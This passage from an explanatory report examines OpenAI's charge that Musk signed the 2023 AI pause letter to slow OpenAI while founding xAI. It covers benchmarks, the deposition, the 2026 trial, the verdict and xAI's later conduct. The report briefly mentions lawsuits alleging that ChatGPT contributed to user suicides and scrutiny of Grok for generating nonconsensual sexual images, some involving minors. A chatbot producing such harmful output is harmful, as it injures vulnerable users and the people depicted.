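| HumanEval | Writing Python code | 48.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| MATH | Harder school mathematics problems | 23.5% | 23.9% | 42.5% |
| Hungarian national high school exam | Mathematics, graded by hand | 41% | 59% | 68% |

GPT-3.5 was the older OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Grok-1 was clearly better than GPT-3.5 at writing code, but only slightly better at the harder mathematics problems. GPT-4 beat Grok-1 on all five tests, narrowly on code and by 29 percentage points on the word problems.

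These figures come from xAI, which described them generously. It said that Grok-1 surpassed every other model trained with a similar amount of computation, including Inflection-1, although its table showed the two tied on the word problems. xAI acknowledged that the standard tests were available online and that its models might have seen the questions during training, so it added the Hungarian exam, which came out after it had collected its training data. Any bias in the figures probably favored Grok-1, so they are good evidence that it was weaker than GPT-4.

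Training Grok-1 would therefore not have breached the letter on any plausible reading of "more powerful than GPT-4". If power meant ability, Grok-1 scored lower than GPT-4 on every test xAI published, so it would not have qualified on those results even if beating GPT-4 at a single skill were enough.

FLI suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it, and xAI itself placed GPT-4 among models trained with "a significantly larger amount of training data and compute resources" than Grok-1. Grok-1's mixture-of-experts design also kept its computing needs down by using only part of its network for each piece of text. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, an online reference on language models, that part was 25% of the model's weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

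xAI did not intend to stay below the threshold. In the same announcement, it said it was preparing its "next jump in model capabilities", with training runs on tens of thousands of specialized chips.

### xAI's schedule and a six-month pause

A six-month pause beginning on March 29 would have ended on September 29. xAI announced itself 15 weeks into that period. The company says it trained Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters (another name for weights), after the announcement, and made the improvements that led to Grok-1 in the two months before the November launch. Work on Grok-0 would thus have fallen mostly or entirely inside the pause, and work on Grok-1 would have begun shortly before it ended. The Prompt Engineering Guide gives October 2023 as the cutoff for Grok-1's pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Grok reached its first users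 five weeks after the pause would have ended.

If every laboratory had complied, xAI could have kept the same schedule while OpenAI waited to train a successor to GPT-4. This would have helped xAI, but probably not enough for it to catch up. By the end of September, it had Grok-0 and an unfinished Grok-1. xAI said Grok-0 approached the abilities of LLaMA 2, an openly available model from Meta, with half the training resources. But Grok-0 scored below GPT-3.5 on all five tests, and even the finished Grok-1 was well short of GPT-4 almost eight months after GPT-4's release.

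Musk could not have known in March how quickly xAI would progress, and FLI had asked for a pause of "at least" six months. A longer pause would have suited xAI better, because it could have kept training stronger models until it matched GPT-4, at which point the limit would have stopped it too.

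## The September 2025 deposition: the charge, the questions and the answers

Five months before they questioned Musk in September 2025, OpenAI's lawyers alleged in the counterclaims that he had backed the 2023 pause letter to hold OpenAI back while he built a rival. The deposition gave OpenAI a chance to ask him about that motive under oath.

### The charge in the counterclaims

OpenAI made the charge in paragraphs 58 to 63, under the heading "Musk begins his attacks on OpenAI while quietly building a competitor". It gave his motive in the preceding paragraphs. Around the time he left the board, Musk had put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change at "0%". OpenAI said it then succeeded without him, and he "could not abide it". In paragraph 58, it alleged that he therefore began a campaign "designed to take down OpenAI and clear the field for himself".

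That sentence joins two motives, wounded pride and commercial ambition. Someone might support a pause because he wants his former partners to fail or because he has a rival product, and either motive could exist without the other. OpenAI could allege both, but evidence of a grudge isn't necessarily evidence of a business plan.

According to OpenAI, Musk incorporated xAI without announcing it (paragraph 59), and days later he "noisily supported" a halt to work beyond GPT-4 (60). His lawyer demanded OpenAI's documents (61), and Musk criticized OpenAI on television (62). He announced xAI only in July, OpenAI said, after spending the intervening months recruiting researchers "with the promise of creating a rival to OpenAI" (63).

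In paragraph 60, OpenAI alleged that the effect of the pause would have been to "stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". The claim that Musk signed for this purpose comes from paragraph 58. The alleged effect is much easier to check than the purpose, because readers can compare it with the letter's terms and xAI's schedule. The allegation about the effect is partly right, since xAI could have kept working while OpenAI waited, though six months would probably not have been enough for it to catch up.

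OpenAI described the letter itself less precisely. It called the whole request a "moratorium", the word FLI had used for what governments should impose if the laboratories failed to arrange a pause. It referred to stopping "development", but FLI had asked laboratories to stop training. It also attributed the warning about "profound risks to society and humanity" to Musk, who had signed the letter but had not written those words. These changes don't affect the logic of the charge, but they make the request sound broader than it was and more like Musk's own.

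OpenAI also offered little direct evidence for the charge. Its account of the 2017 fight over control quoted Musk's emails at length, but its six paragraphs on 2023 quoted no message in which he discussed the letter and named nobody to whom he had explained his signature. The only source they cited was the CNBC interview from May. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had the 2017 emails in its own files, while anything Musk wrote about the letter would have been in his.

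### The ruling on the counterclaims and Musk's answer

Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims. She refused on August 12, 2025, weeks before the deposition, so he had to face the allegation of a "years-long harassment campaign", according to Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). A judge deciding such a request assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore let the counterclaims proceed without deciding whether OpenAI's allegations were true.

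The pause letter played a small part in the counterclaims that survived. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) that the surviving claims under California's unfair competition law arose from Musk's media appearances promoting his bid for OpenAI's assets. Gonzalez Rogers found this publicity too far removed from courtroom advocacy to be covered by the litigation privilege, which protects what people say in pursuing a lawsuit.

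OpenAI would have struggled to win damages over Musk's signature on an open letter, because signing one is ordinary public advocacy. The letter was more useful as evidence about what he did later. If Musk already wanted to slow OpenAI down in March 2023, his $97.375 billion bid in February 2025 looks more like another attempt to do so than a serious offer.

*Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (MLex, August 10, 2026) reported that Musk had formally responded to 127 specific allegations. He denied, for example, having been "incensed" in the dispute over control. MLex did not report how he answered the six paragraphs containing the charge. He could hardly have disputed that he signed the letter or that he incorporated xAI the same month, so any real disagreement would be over why he did these things and how OpenAI characterized them.

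He also pleaded "unclean hands", accusing OpenAI of "inequitable conduct that violates conscience and good faith". This defense applies when someone asks a court for a remedy based on fairness, such as the injunction OpenAI had requested, after behaving badly in the same matter. It could succeed even if everything OpenAI alleged about the letter were true, so we can't infer anything from it about Musk's reasons for signing.

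### The questions about the letter

The court's rulings on the evidence and the extracts OpenAI has published do not include the exact words of the exchange about the letter. The OECD, an international organization that tracks AI incidents, summarized press coverage of the deposition in *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes*, but that summary does not include them either. The reason Musk gave for signing, and anything he said about xAI in the same exchange, therefore cannot be quoted from these sources.

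It is also unclear which of OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk. The counterclaims list seven lawyers from two firms, Morrison & Foerster and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. One of them, William Savitt, cross-examined Musk at trial, but another lawyer on the team could have taken the deposition.

The missing wording is of limited importance. If Musk testified that he signed because he was worried about AI, that would not show he was sincere, since someone who had signed to hurt a competitor would say the same. An admission that he wanted to slow OpenAI down would have been powerful evidence because it would have gone against his interest. A denial could do little more than commit him to a position that OpenAI could compare with documents from the time and with what he told the jury.

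More specific questions would have been harder to answer the same way regardless of motive. Four of them would have done the most to test the charge:

| Question | Why the answer would matter | What other evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| On what day did Musk sign? | It would settle whether he had already incorporated xAI | Probably between March 14 and 29, after the incorporation |
| Did he tell FLI about xAI? | It would be harder to accuse him of concealment if the organizers knew | FLI listed him under SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter only |
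| Did he intend xAI to observe the pause? | It would show whether he accepted the limit for his own company | xAI had no model near the limit in 2023 |
| Did he discuss the letter with anyone he was recruiting? | Messages from the time would be better evidence than his memory two years later | OpenAI quoted none in the counterclaims |

The rulings do not show whether OpenAI's lawyers asked any of these in September, or whether Musk avoided answering. Savitt raised the subject of the second question at the trial, when he asked why Musk hadn't disclosed xAI. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to the live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

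### The comparison of ChatGPT and Grok

In the same deposition, Musk attacked OpenAI's safety record. According to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, he linked ChatGPT to suicides and mental health harms among its users, citing ongoing lawsuits, and claimed that his own chatbot, Grok, had a safer record. The OECD warns that the summary does not represent its official views, so it is adequate evidence of the gist of his claim but not of his exact wording.

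Musk was right that people had sued, but a lawsuit is only an allegation of harm. To establish that ChatGPT contributed to a death, a court would have to examine what the person and the chatbot wrote, what else was happening in the person's life, and whether a safer design would have made a difference. The OECD described the suits as ongoing and reported no finding that ChatGPT had caused a death.

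The OECD labeled the matter an "incident" rather than a "hazard" because, it said, the lawsuits and investigations confirmed that harm had occurred. But those proceedings confirmed only that people were making serious accusations. Some or all of the accusations may turn out to be right, but Musk's testimony adds no evidence either way, because he was repeating other people's claims about a competitor's product.

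His comparison with Grok also doesn't account for how many people use each chatbot. OpenAI said in the counterclaims that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT for free every week. With so many users, a chatbot will talk to many people in crisis, and some of them will come to harm whatever it writes. A less popular chatbot could be just as dangerous, or more so, and attract no lawsuits. A fair comparison would require measuring how often each responds badly to people at risk, for instance by giving both the same conversations, rather than counting lawsuits.

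ChatGPT's large number of users does not excuse OpenAI, and it gives the company more reason to find out how its product treats vulnerable people. By the time the public learned of Musk's comparison, Grok was also under scrutiny for creating nonconsensual sexual images, some of them involving minors.

None of this bears directly on why Musk signed the letter. Grok did not exist in March 2023, and the pause would have left ChatGPT on the market. The comparison is more relevant to the reason he gave that July for founding xAI, which was that if nobody would pause, he should build a safer system himself. If Grok were safer, that would support his argument for building it.

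### How the testimony became public

Parts of Musk's deposition were public before February 2026. OpenAI had quoted his remark about being "swindled" in its motion for summary judgment. Then, in January, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. The journalist Alex Heath reviewed them in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* and listed partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and several former OpenAI executives and directors (Heath, 2026). He did not mention a deposition of Musk among them, but did not present the list as complete.

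Musk's lawyers were using his transcript by January 16, when OpenAI reproduced a passage from one of their filings in a blog post. The passage cites "Ex. 1 (Musk Tr.)" at pages 70 to 72, 78 to 79 and 95 for the founders' discussions in 2017 about how to fund OpenAI, including the idea of a for-profit arm. So the public already knew in January that Musk had testified, and had some idea of what he said about OpenAI's structure. The February filing added his testimony about the pause letter and his comparison of the chatbots.

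The timing fits a dispute over what evidence the jury would see. Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft filed briefs on that question on February 25, according to *Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety* (Koenig, 2026). MLex covered Musk's side in *Musk files motions in limine seeking to limit scope of California trial*. A motion in limine is a pretrial request to keep evidence from the jury. Lawyers usually attach the disputed evidence, and attachments go on the public docket unless the judge agrees to seal them.

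In one of these motions, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep the nine-person jury from hearing anything about xAI's business and competitive practices, its bid for OpenAI's assets, and Grok. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the motion's 14 exhibits as including deposition testimony but does not name the witnesses. Musk's own testimony about xAI would have been an obvious exhibit, so this motion or OpenAI's response to it probably explains the February release. If it was the motion, Musk's own filing made the testimony public.

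In her March 25 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant" and wrote that his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". She rejected his grounds for excluding the attached testimony but also refused to let the parties hold a "mini-trial" about xAI and the details of its articles of incorporation. Her ruling allowed OpenAI to ask the jury to consider whether Musk had acted out of self-interest, a question she did not decide.

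### Evidence for the charge

The facts cited for the charge strengthen it only to the extent that they would be unlikely if Musk had signed purely out of concern.

Musk incorporated xAI on March 9 and very probably signed the letter within the next three weeks, so he had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI when he signed. The timing is suspicious, but the success of ChatGPT alone could have prompted both acts. It would have alarmed someone who feared advanced AI, and shown anyone who wanted to sell it how large the market was. Either motive would explain why Musk was busy with AI in early 2023, so the timing shows that he had a conflict of interest but doesn't establish why he signed.

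His silence about xAI is stronger evidence. The letter's readers would have wanted to know that one of its most famous signatories had just founded a company that stood to gain. Heath quoted the deposition of Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, who said the board had discussed what outside involvement its members could have. By April 2023 it had decided that close involvement with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's was too great a conflict. Musk was no longer a director and xAI had not yet trained anything, but he had founded it to train such models.

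He had also exchanged emails with Altman only weeks earlier, in February 2023. Altman told Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, and asked what he thought the company should do differently. Altman also assured him that OpenAI was recruiting very little from Tesla and would take care not to harm it, so competition for staff was already an issue between them. Musk was approaching researchers about a rival laboratory at around the same time, but he did not mention this in the part of the exchange that Heath published.

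Founders may keep a new company quiet for ordinary reasons, such as hiring people before competitors can make them a better offer. Musk's plans were also not a complete secret, since The Information had reported the recruiting in February. OpenAI may have known more than the charge implies. In its January 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate who sat on its board, stepped down as Musk "prepared to launch xAI". OpenAI gave no date and did not explain what the other directors understood at the time. Still, Musk could have told FLI or the public about the company when he signed, and there is no sign that he did, which counts against his candor whatever his motive was.

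OpenAI's argument about the threshold is weaker. Musk did not choose the threshold, if FLI's account of the drafting is right, although the limit would have stopped OpenAI first and a newcomer much later. OpenAI gave some idea of the gap in its counterclaims, where it said that GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. A pause would also have been a poor way for Musk to help xAI. By OpenAI's own description, it would have let "all others" catch up, including Google and Anthropic, which were far closer to GPT-4 than xAI was. Musk had helped to found OpenAI because he did not want Google to dominate AI, so it would have been odd for him to give Google six months to draw level with OpenAI.

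OpenAI also relied on what Musk did later. In November 2024 he asked the court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI's restructuring and, by OpenAI's account, much of its business. In February 2025, while Gonzalez Rogers was still considering the request, he made the bid for OpenAI's assets. She denied the request in full that March. Ron Baron, one of the investors behind the bid, allegedly suggested in an interview that its purpose was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. If these allegations are accurate, Musk was willing by early 2025 to obstruct a competitor in several ways. But his relations with OpenAI had deteriorated a great deal since 2023, and it is somewhat circular to use the later campaign to interpret the letter while counting the letter as the start of the campaign.

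### Evidence against the charge

Musk's record of warnings is the best evidence in his favor. He had been calling AI dangerous in public since 2014, when he had no AI laboratory, and he had given FLI $10 million for safety research. Axios reported that Savitt raised doubts at trial about Musk's meeting with President Obama. Those doubts don't weaken the evidence of his public statements or the donation, because neither depends on his memory.

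The February emails are a rare record of how Musk discussed the subject in private. When Altman complained about his attacks, Musk apologized for being hurtful but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He wrote this about a month before he signed the letter, and it did not become public for almost three years. The email is consistent with Musk believing what he said in public, though he may have been posturing in private too, especially to someone he was quarreling with. Altman agreed about the stakes but replied that he didn't see how attacking OpenAI on Twitter helped. His objection was fair, and a similar one could be raised about Musk signing the letter while starting a laboratory.

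Musk's defenders can also point out that most of the thousands of people who signed had no competing company. This shows that the letter could appeal to people for reasons unrelated to business, which makes a sincere explanation plausible for Musk as well. It can't show more than that, because Musk, unlike most signatories, did have a competing company. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy are better comparisons, since they also ran AI companies. But both signed openly as the heads of those companies, so readers could take their interests into account, which they couldn't do with Musk's.

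The letter's terms also count modestly in Musk's favor. FLI addressed it to "all AI labs" and made no exception for new ones, so Musk formally asked the same of xAI as of OpenAI. In practice, the limit would have held xAI back only if the pause had lasted well beyond six months, which Musk could not rule out.

Musk's prediction that the laboratories would ignore the letter is a weaker defense than it seems, because it doesn't help us tell whether he signed to hold OpenAI back or to make people safer. If the pause was unlikely to do one, it was equally unlikely to do the other. His prediction suggests that he signed mainly to go on record, as he said that June. Someone who sincerely feared AI might well want that, but so might someone about to sell an AI system on his reputation for caution.

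Apart from safety and business, Musk may have signed because he believed OpenAI had betrayed the purpose he had paid for. According to his lawyers, whose account Gonzalez Rogers cited in the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and hired lawyers to investigate. A letter asking everyone to stop at OpenAI's newest product would have appealed to someone with that grievance even if he had no company of his own. This explanation is close to OpenAI's claim of wounded pride, though Musk would call his complaint justified.

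### How concern and self-interest can coexist

Musk could have sincerely feared AI and also wanted to control it, and the fear could have strengthened that desire. If he believed that AI might decide the future of civilization, and that he was more trustworthy than the people at OpenAI, then slowing them down and overtaking them would both have seemed like ways to make the world safer. But both sides in the case had reasons to treat these motives as alternatives. It suited OpenAI to portray his warnings as a cover for ambition, while Musk benefited from presenting his ambition as a consequence of them.

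Self-interest can still distort a sincere belief. It may affect which dangers a person emphasizes, whom he asks to make sacrifices, and what he leaves out. In March 2023, the clearest sign of this was Musk's silence about xAI.

OpenAI's leaders mixed the same motives. In 2022, Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, and Sutskever discussed how to respond to Stability AI, Mostaque's company, which released its models openly. In messages that Heath quoted, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". In one message, Murati wanted OpenAI to set standards, bring its technology to as many people as possible, and "maximize our chance of maintaining lead, reducing competition". She also objected to rushing out a release just because Stability was about to publish a similar model. It would be unfair to conclude from this that her talk of public benefit was fake,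 and it would be just as unfair to conclude that about Musk from his mixed motives.

Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, had advised on the pause letter and signed it. He was prepared to testify that AI companies have "very strong incentives" to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks, a view that applies to Musk's company as well as to OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to keep this testimony from the jury. Gonzalez Rogers allowed it, finding that Russell's evidence about the technology and its risks was not unfairly prejudicial to OpenAI "when Musk has independently pursued his own for-profit AI company".

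The evidence supports a narrower charge than the one OpenAI made. Musk publicly supported a pause in which he had an undisclosed financial interest, and he probably understood that it would hold back a company he resented. The claim that he signed for that reason is an inference, and his long record on AI safety makes it less likely that business was his only reason. A March 2023 message in which he discussed how the letter would affect OpenAI could change this assessment, but OpenAI cited none when it made the charge.

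The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own company. The jury's verdict was about timing and did not settle that accusation. Almost three months later, Musk was still answering the counterclaims.

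## The 2026 trial: the same question before a jury

Musk was the first witness when *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified for three days. On the last day, April 30, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked him in front of the jury why he hadn't disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter.

### The exchange about the letter

Savitt asked about openness before turning to the letter, according to The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*, an April 30 post from its live blog of the trial. He brought up emails in which Musk had seemed comfortable with OpenAI keeping some work closed, including one where Musk replied "yup" to a comment that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. Savitt asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said.

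Then Savitt asked about the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it, as *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* recorded.

His answer was accurate. The letter bound nobody and contained no request for signatories to declare their business interests. But that doesn't explain his silence very well. An open letter can only persuade, and it does so largely through the names on it. Its readers therefore have more reason to want to know about a signatory's conflicts of interest than readers of a binding agreement, which constrains the people who sign it whatever their motives.

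The fact that others signed the letter doesn't help him much either, since few of them had just founded an AI laboratory. He could have given better answers, such as that a February 2023 press report had described his plans or that he needed to recruit quietly, but The Verge didn't report him giving either.

The answer also made the letter sound trivial, which fits poorly with the rest of his testimony. Axios reported that he had told jurors earlier that week that he talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety. The pause letter was among the most prominent warnings he ever signed. He could consistently regard it as sincere and legally trivial, but he could hardly take credit for the warning while treating it as too minor to require candor.

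The Verge quoted only a few words of the answer and paraphrased the question, so Musk may have said more. He complained during the cross-examination that Savitt kept cutting him off. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers admonished Savitt for not letting Musk answer one question. She rejected Musk's other complaint, that Savitt was asking leading questions, which are generally allowed on cross-examination.

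The day before, Savitt had asked about an older conflict of interest. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Savitt suggested Musk was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers for his other companies in 2017, while he owed duties to OpenAI as a board member. Musk had helped recruit the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla. He had also told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with their pitching jobs to people at OpenAI. "I believe it's a free world," Musk told the court. As with the letter, he defended his freedom to act, which is different from saying he had been open about it.

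### Whether the answer conflicts with the deposition

Musk's trial answer doesn't conflict with anything known from the September 2025 deposition, because it gives no reason for signing the letter. At trial, Savitt asked him why he had left something out, while OpenAI's charge was about why he signed. Musk could have given the same answer about disclosure whether he signed out of fear of AI, to hurt OpenAI, or for both reasons.

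The two would conflict only if he had said something more specific in the deposition, such as that he told FLI about xAI, or that he considered disclosing the company and decided against it.

Savitt used the deposition elsewhere in the cross-examination. He began the April 30 session by suggesting that Musk had changed his sworn account of what he read in a 2018 term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit arm, according to Local News Matters, which carried Bay City News's trial reports. A courtroom sketch from that day shows the deposition playing on a screen while Savitt questions Musk. The Verge's post mentions no such challenge over the letter, but the post is so short that the omission is only weak evidence that Savitt had found no discrepancy.

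### What Musk said about running xAI for profit

Musk's testimony about xAI's structure is more relevant to his explanation in July 2023 that a pause wasn't realistic, so he would build a safer AI himself. Questioned by his own lawyer, Steven Molo, he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He said the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

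On April 29, Savitt asked Musk whether operating an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, and Musk said, "Yes."

The concession weakens Musk's case for founding xAI. If he wanted to build the safer alternative, he chose a structure that he believed made it less safe, and xAI would have to make up for that with better technology or leadership. The concession doesn't show that xAI is less safe than OpenAI, because both companies share the risk he acknowledged.

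He was also inconsistent about how large the risk was. Axios reported that when Savitt asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, he said the company couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit. By that reasoning, xAI couldn't be safe either. "Some safety risk" is easier to defend but much milder than what he had told Molo.

Musk said repeatedly that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". This complaint about broken promises to donors is coherent and was close to his legal claim. But it does little to support his safety argument, since a company that has always sought profit faces the same commercial pressures as one that converted.

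Savitt also asked why, if nonprofit ownership mattered so much, Musk had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI. "I did. I created OpenAI," he replied. "Why would I create another one?" Local News Matters called this his best moment of the cross-examination.

It was a good reply to the question as Savitt put it, but Musk's own lawsuit supplies a reason to create another nonprofit. He argued that OpenAI had stopped being the nonprofit he paid for, and he had complained about this publicly in February 2023, the month before he incorporated xAI. If he still thought a nonprofit was the safest way to build AGI, he needed a new one. He could have argued that a nonprofit could never raise enough money, which all the founders had come to fear by 2017. But OpenAI used that argument to defend its for-profit arm, so it would have been awkward for him to make.

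Savitt pointed out that Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink were also for-profit businesses. He raised Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, made with several for-profit investors, and implied that Musk would have run those assets for profit as well. Musk told jurors little about xAI's business. SpaceX, which had recently acquired xAI, was preparing to go public, and Axios reported that legal limits on what a company may say during that period allowed him to avoid elaborating.

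### The "safety card" and the "jackass" remark

Savitt asked Musk whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card". Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Axios explained that the phrase is an informal name for a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. xAI publishes its own version, called a "model card".

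Ars Technica counted this among Musk's worst moments because he admitted not knowing what safety cards were, although his own company issues them. Savitt's wording partly excuses him, since neither company uses that term, but someone familiar with either company's cards would probably have guessed what Savitt meant. In the pause letter, FLI had asked for safety protocols that outside experts could audit, and system cards are among the main documents outsiders can use to check a developer's safety work. Musk's unfamiliarity with them suggests that he wasn't closely involved in this side of xAI's work by 2026, but it is weak evidence of what he believed in 2023.

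The jury also heard that, during Musk's time at OpenAI, he called a young safety researcher a "jackass" after the researcher warned him at an all-hands meeting that racing to build AGI could be unsafe, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The pause letter contained a similar warning. Musk may have changed his mind by 2023, or he may have objected to racing mainly when other people were ahead. Savitt encouraged the second reading. Axios summed up his theme as Musk's safety concerns growing sharper "whenever someone else had the wheel".

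### The limits on evidence about AI risk

Gonzalez Rogers let jurors hear that AI could be dangerous. Before the trial, she had agreed to let Stuart Russell testify for Musk but ruled that he could not give an opinion on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

On the morning of April 30, before the jury came in, the lawyers argued about the scope of that ruling. A slide Molo had prepared for Russell's testimony referred to the risk of a catastrophic event, and OpenAI objected. Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates, and that Russell could still mention the risk. Gonzalez Rogers said Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

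The judge explained that the case was about a charitable trust. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to Fortune, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* reported that Musk's own references to the Terminator films had also irritated her, and quoted her as saying, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case."

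Molo protested that it was ironic for OpenAI, which presented itself as a company devoted to AI safety, to try to stop the jury from hearing about extinction. "It is a real risk," he said. The judge answered, "I believe that you believe that," and added, "It is also ironic that your client is developing the same technology." She also said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

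Gonzalez Rogers was responding to a lawyer's argument with the jury out of the room, so her remark was not a ruling and the jurors should not have considered it. She did not mention the letter, but she had noticed the same tension between Musk's warnings and his business that Savitt was exploiting. A trial about charitable gifts was a poor place to test whether Musk's 2023 explanation resolved that tension.

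Russell told jurors about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to SecurityWeek. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage". *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* reported that Russell described a tension between pursuing AGI and keeping it safe. It also noted that Musk contradicted himself by signing the same letter as Russell while launching a for-profit laboratory.

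These limits made it harder for jurors to judge Musk's reasons for signing. A sincere signatory would most naturally have cited the danger of losing control of advanced AI, and jurors could not hear an expert say whether that fear was reasonable. This probably did Musk little harm, because he had already told them that AI might kill everyone, and Savitt questioned whether Musk had acted as though he believed in the danger without disputing the danger itself.

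### The verdict and what the jury decided

The jury returned its verdict on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation. It had heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. All nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late.

The jury was only advisory, so the binding decision was up to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," and found "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

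The time limit differed between the claims. The American Bazaar (2026) listed the three cut-off dates:

| Claim | Against whom | Cut-off date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 5, 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 5, 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | November 14, 2021 | Failed along with the first claim |

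Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024 and added Microsoft that November, so the cut-off dates fall two or three years before those filings. Broadly, a claim was too late if he could have brought it before its cut-off date.

All three dates come before March 2023, when Musk incorporated xAI and signed the letter. The latest is seven months earlier. The jury was deciding a question about that earlier period, so the letter could have influenced its answer only by making Musk seem more or less believable.

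Even that influence is impossible to detect in the verdict, because jurors could have believed all of Musk's testimony and still found that he sued too late. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, showed them a post from September 24, 2020, in which Musk wrote, "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Musk testified that he meant it at the time, but that Altman later reassured him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission. A juror could believe this and still think Musk had seen enough by then to investigate.

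The verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). The jury made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and the form had no question about why Musk signed the letter. Even a full verdict on his claims would not have settled why he signed, because those claims concerned his donations and what OpenAI did with them. OpenAI's counterclaims alleged that he backed the pause to help his own company, but they were not part of this trial.

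But both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. Savitt called the lawsuit the work of a competitor who had not got his way, and OpenAI said the short deliberation showed that it was a "contrivance". A jury can reject a claim as late without finding that the plaintiff was insincere. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, described the result more accurately when he told Bay City News that "the whole thing ended on a calendar", meaning that the case was decided on timing.

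### The appeal and the counterclaims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and dismissed the outcome as a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Molo said there were strong grounds for an appeal.

Musk faced two obstacles to an appeal, the first of them procedural. In federal court, a party usually can't appeal until the judge has resolved every claim in the case. Gonzalez Rogers had sent only part of this case to trial, and Musk's other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remained. Molo said he expected to ask the court for permission to appeal without waiting for them. It is unclear whether he obtained it.

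The second obstacle was that the question of when the time limit ran out was factual, which Gonzalez Rogers suggested might make an appeal difficult, DW reported. Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh but usually leave findings of fact in place unless they are clearly wrong. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, such as a mistake in how the judge explained the time limits to the jury.

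If he succeeded, further proceedings on his claims against OpenAI would likely follow. Savitt could then question him about the letter again, but the court would still not need to decide why he signed it.

The counterclaims, which survived the verdict, are a more direct way to get an answer. But the unfair competition claims among them concern Musk's 2025 bid, so OpenAI could win those without proving anything about March 2023.

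As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Ninth Circuit had ruled on an appeal. Such appeals often take more than a year. There was also no sign that the counterclaims had gone to trial or been settled, which left OpenAI's allegation about the letter without a ruling more than three and a half years after Musk signed it.

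## 2023 to 2026: xAI's conduct compared with what the letter asked

Musk said in 2023 that he founded xAI because nobody would pause and he could at least build a safer AI. xAI's later conduct shows how far the company followed the requests he had endorsed in the letter, but not what he was thinking when he signed it.

### Restraint in scaling

FLI had asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Grok-2, which xAI released in August 2024, was probably the first Grok model to pass GPT-4 overall. xAI reported a score of 87.5% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against GPT-4's 86.4%. xAI published benchmark results with the model but no system card, and had not yet written a policy for managing serious risks.

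By then the six months had long passed, so xAI didn't break the letter's main request if that request was only for a six-month pause. If the letter meant that laboratories should wait until they were confident about the effects, xAI did no better than its rivals, since no other laboratory had paused.

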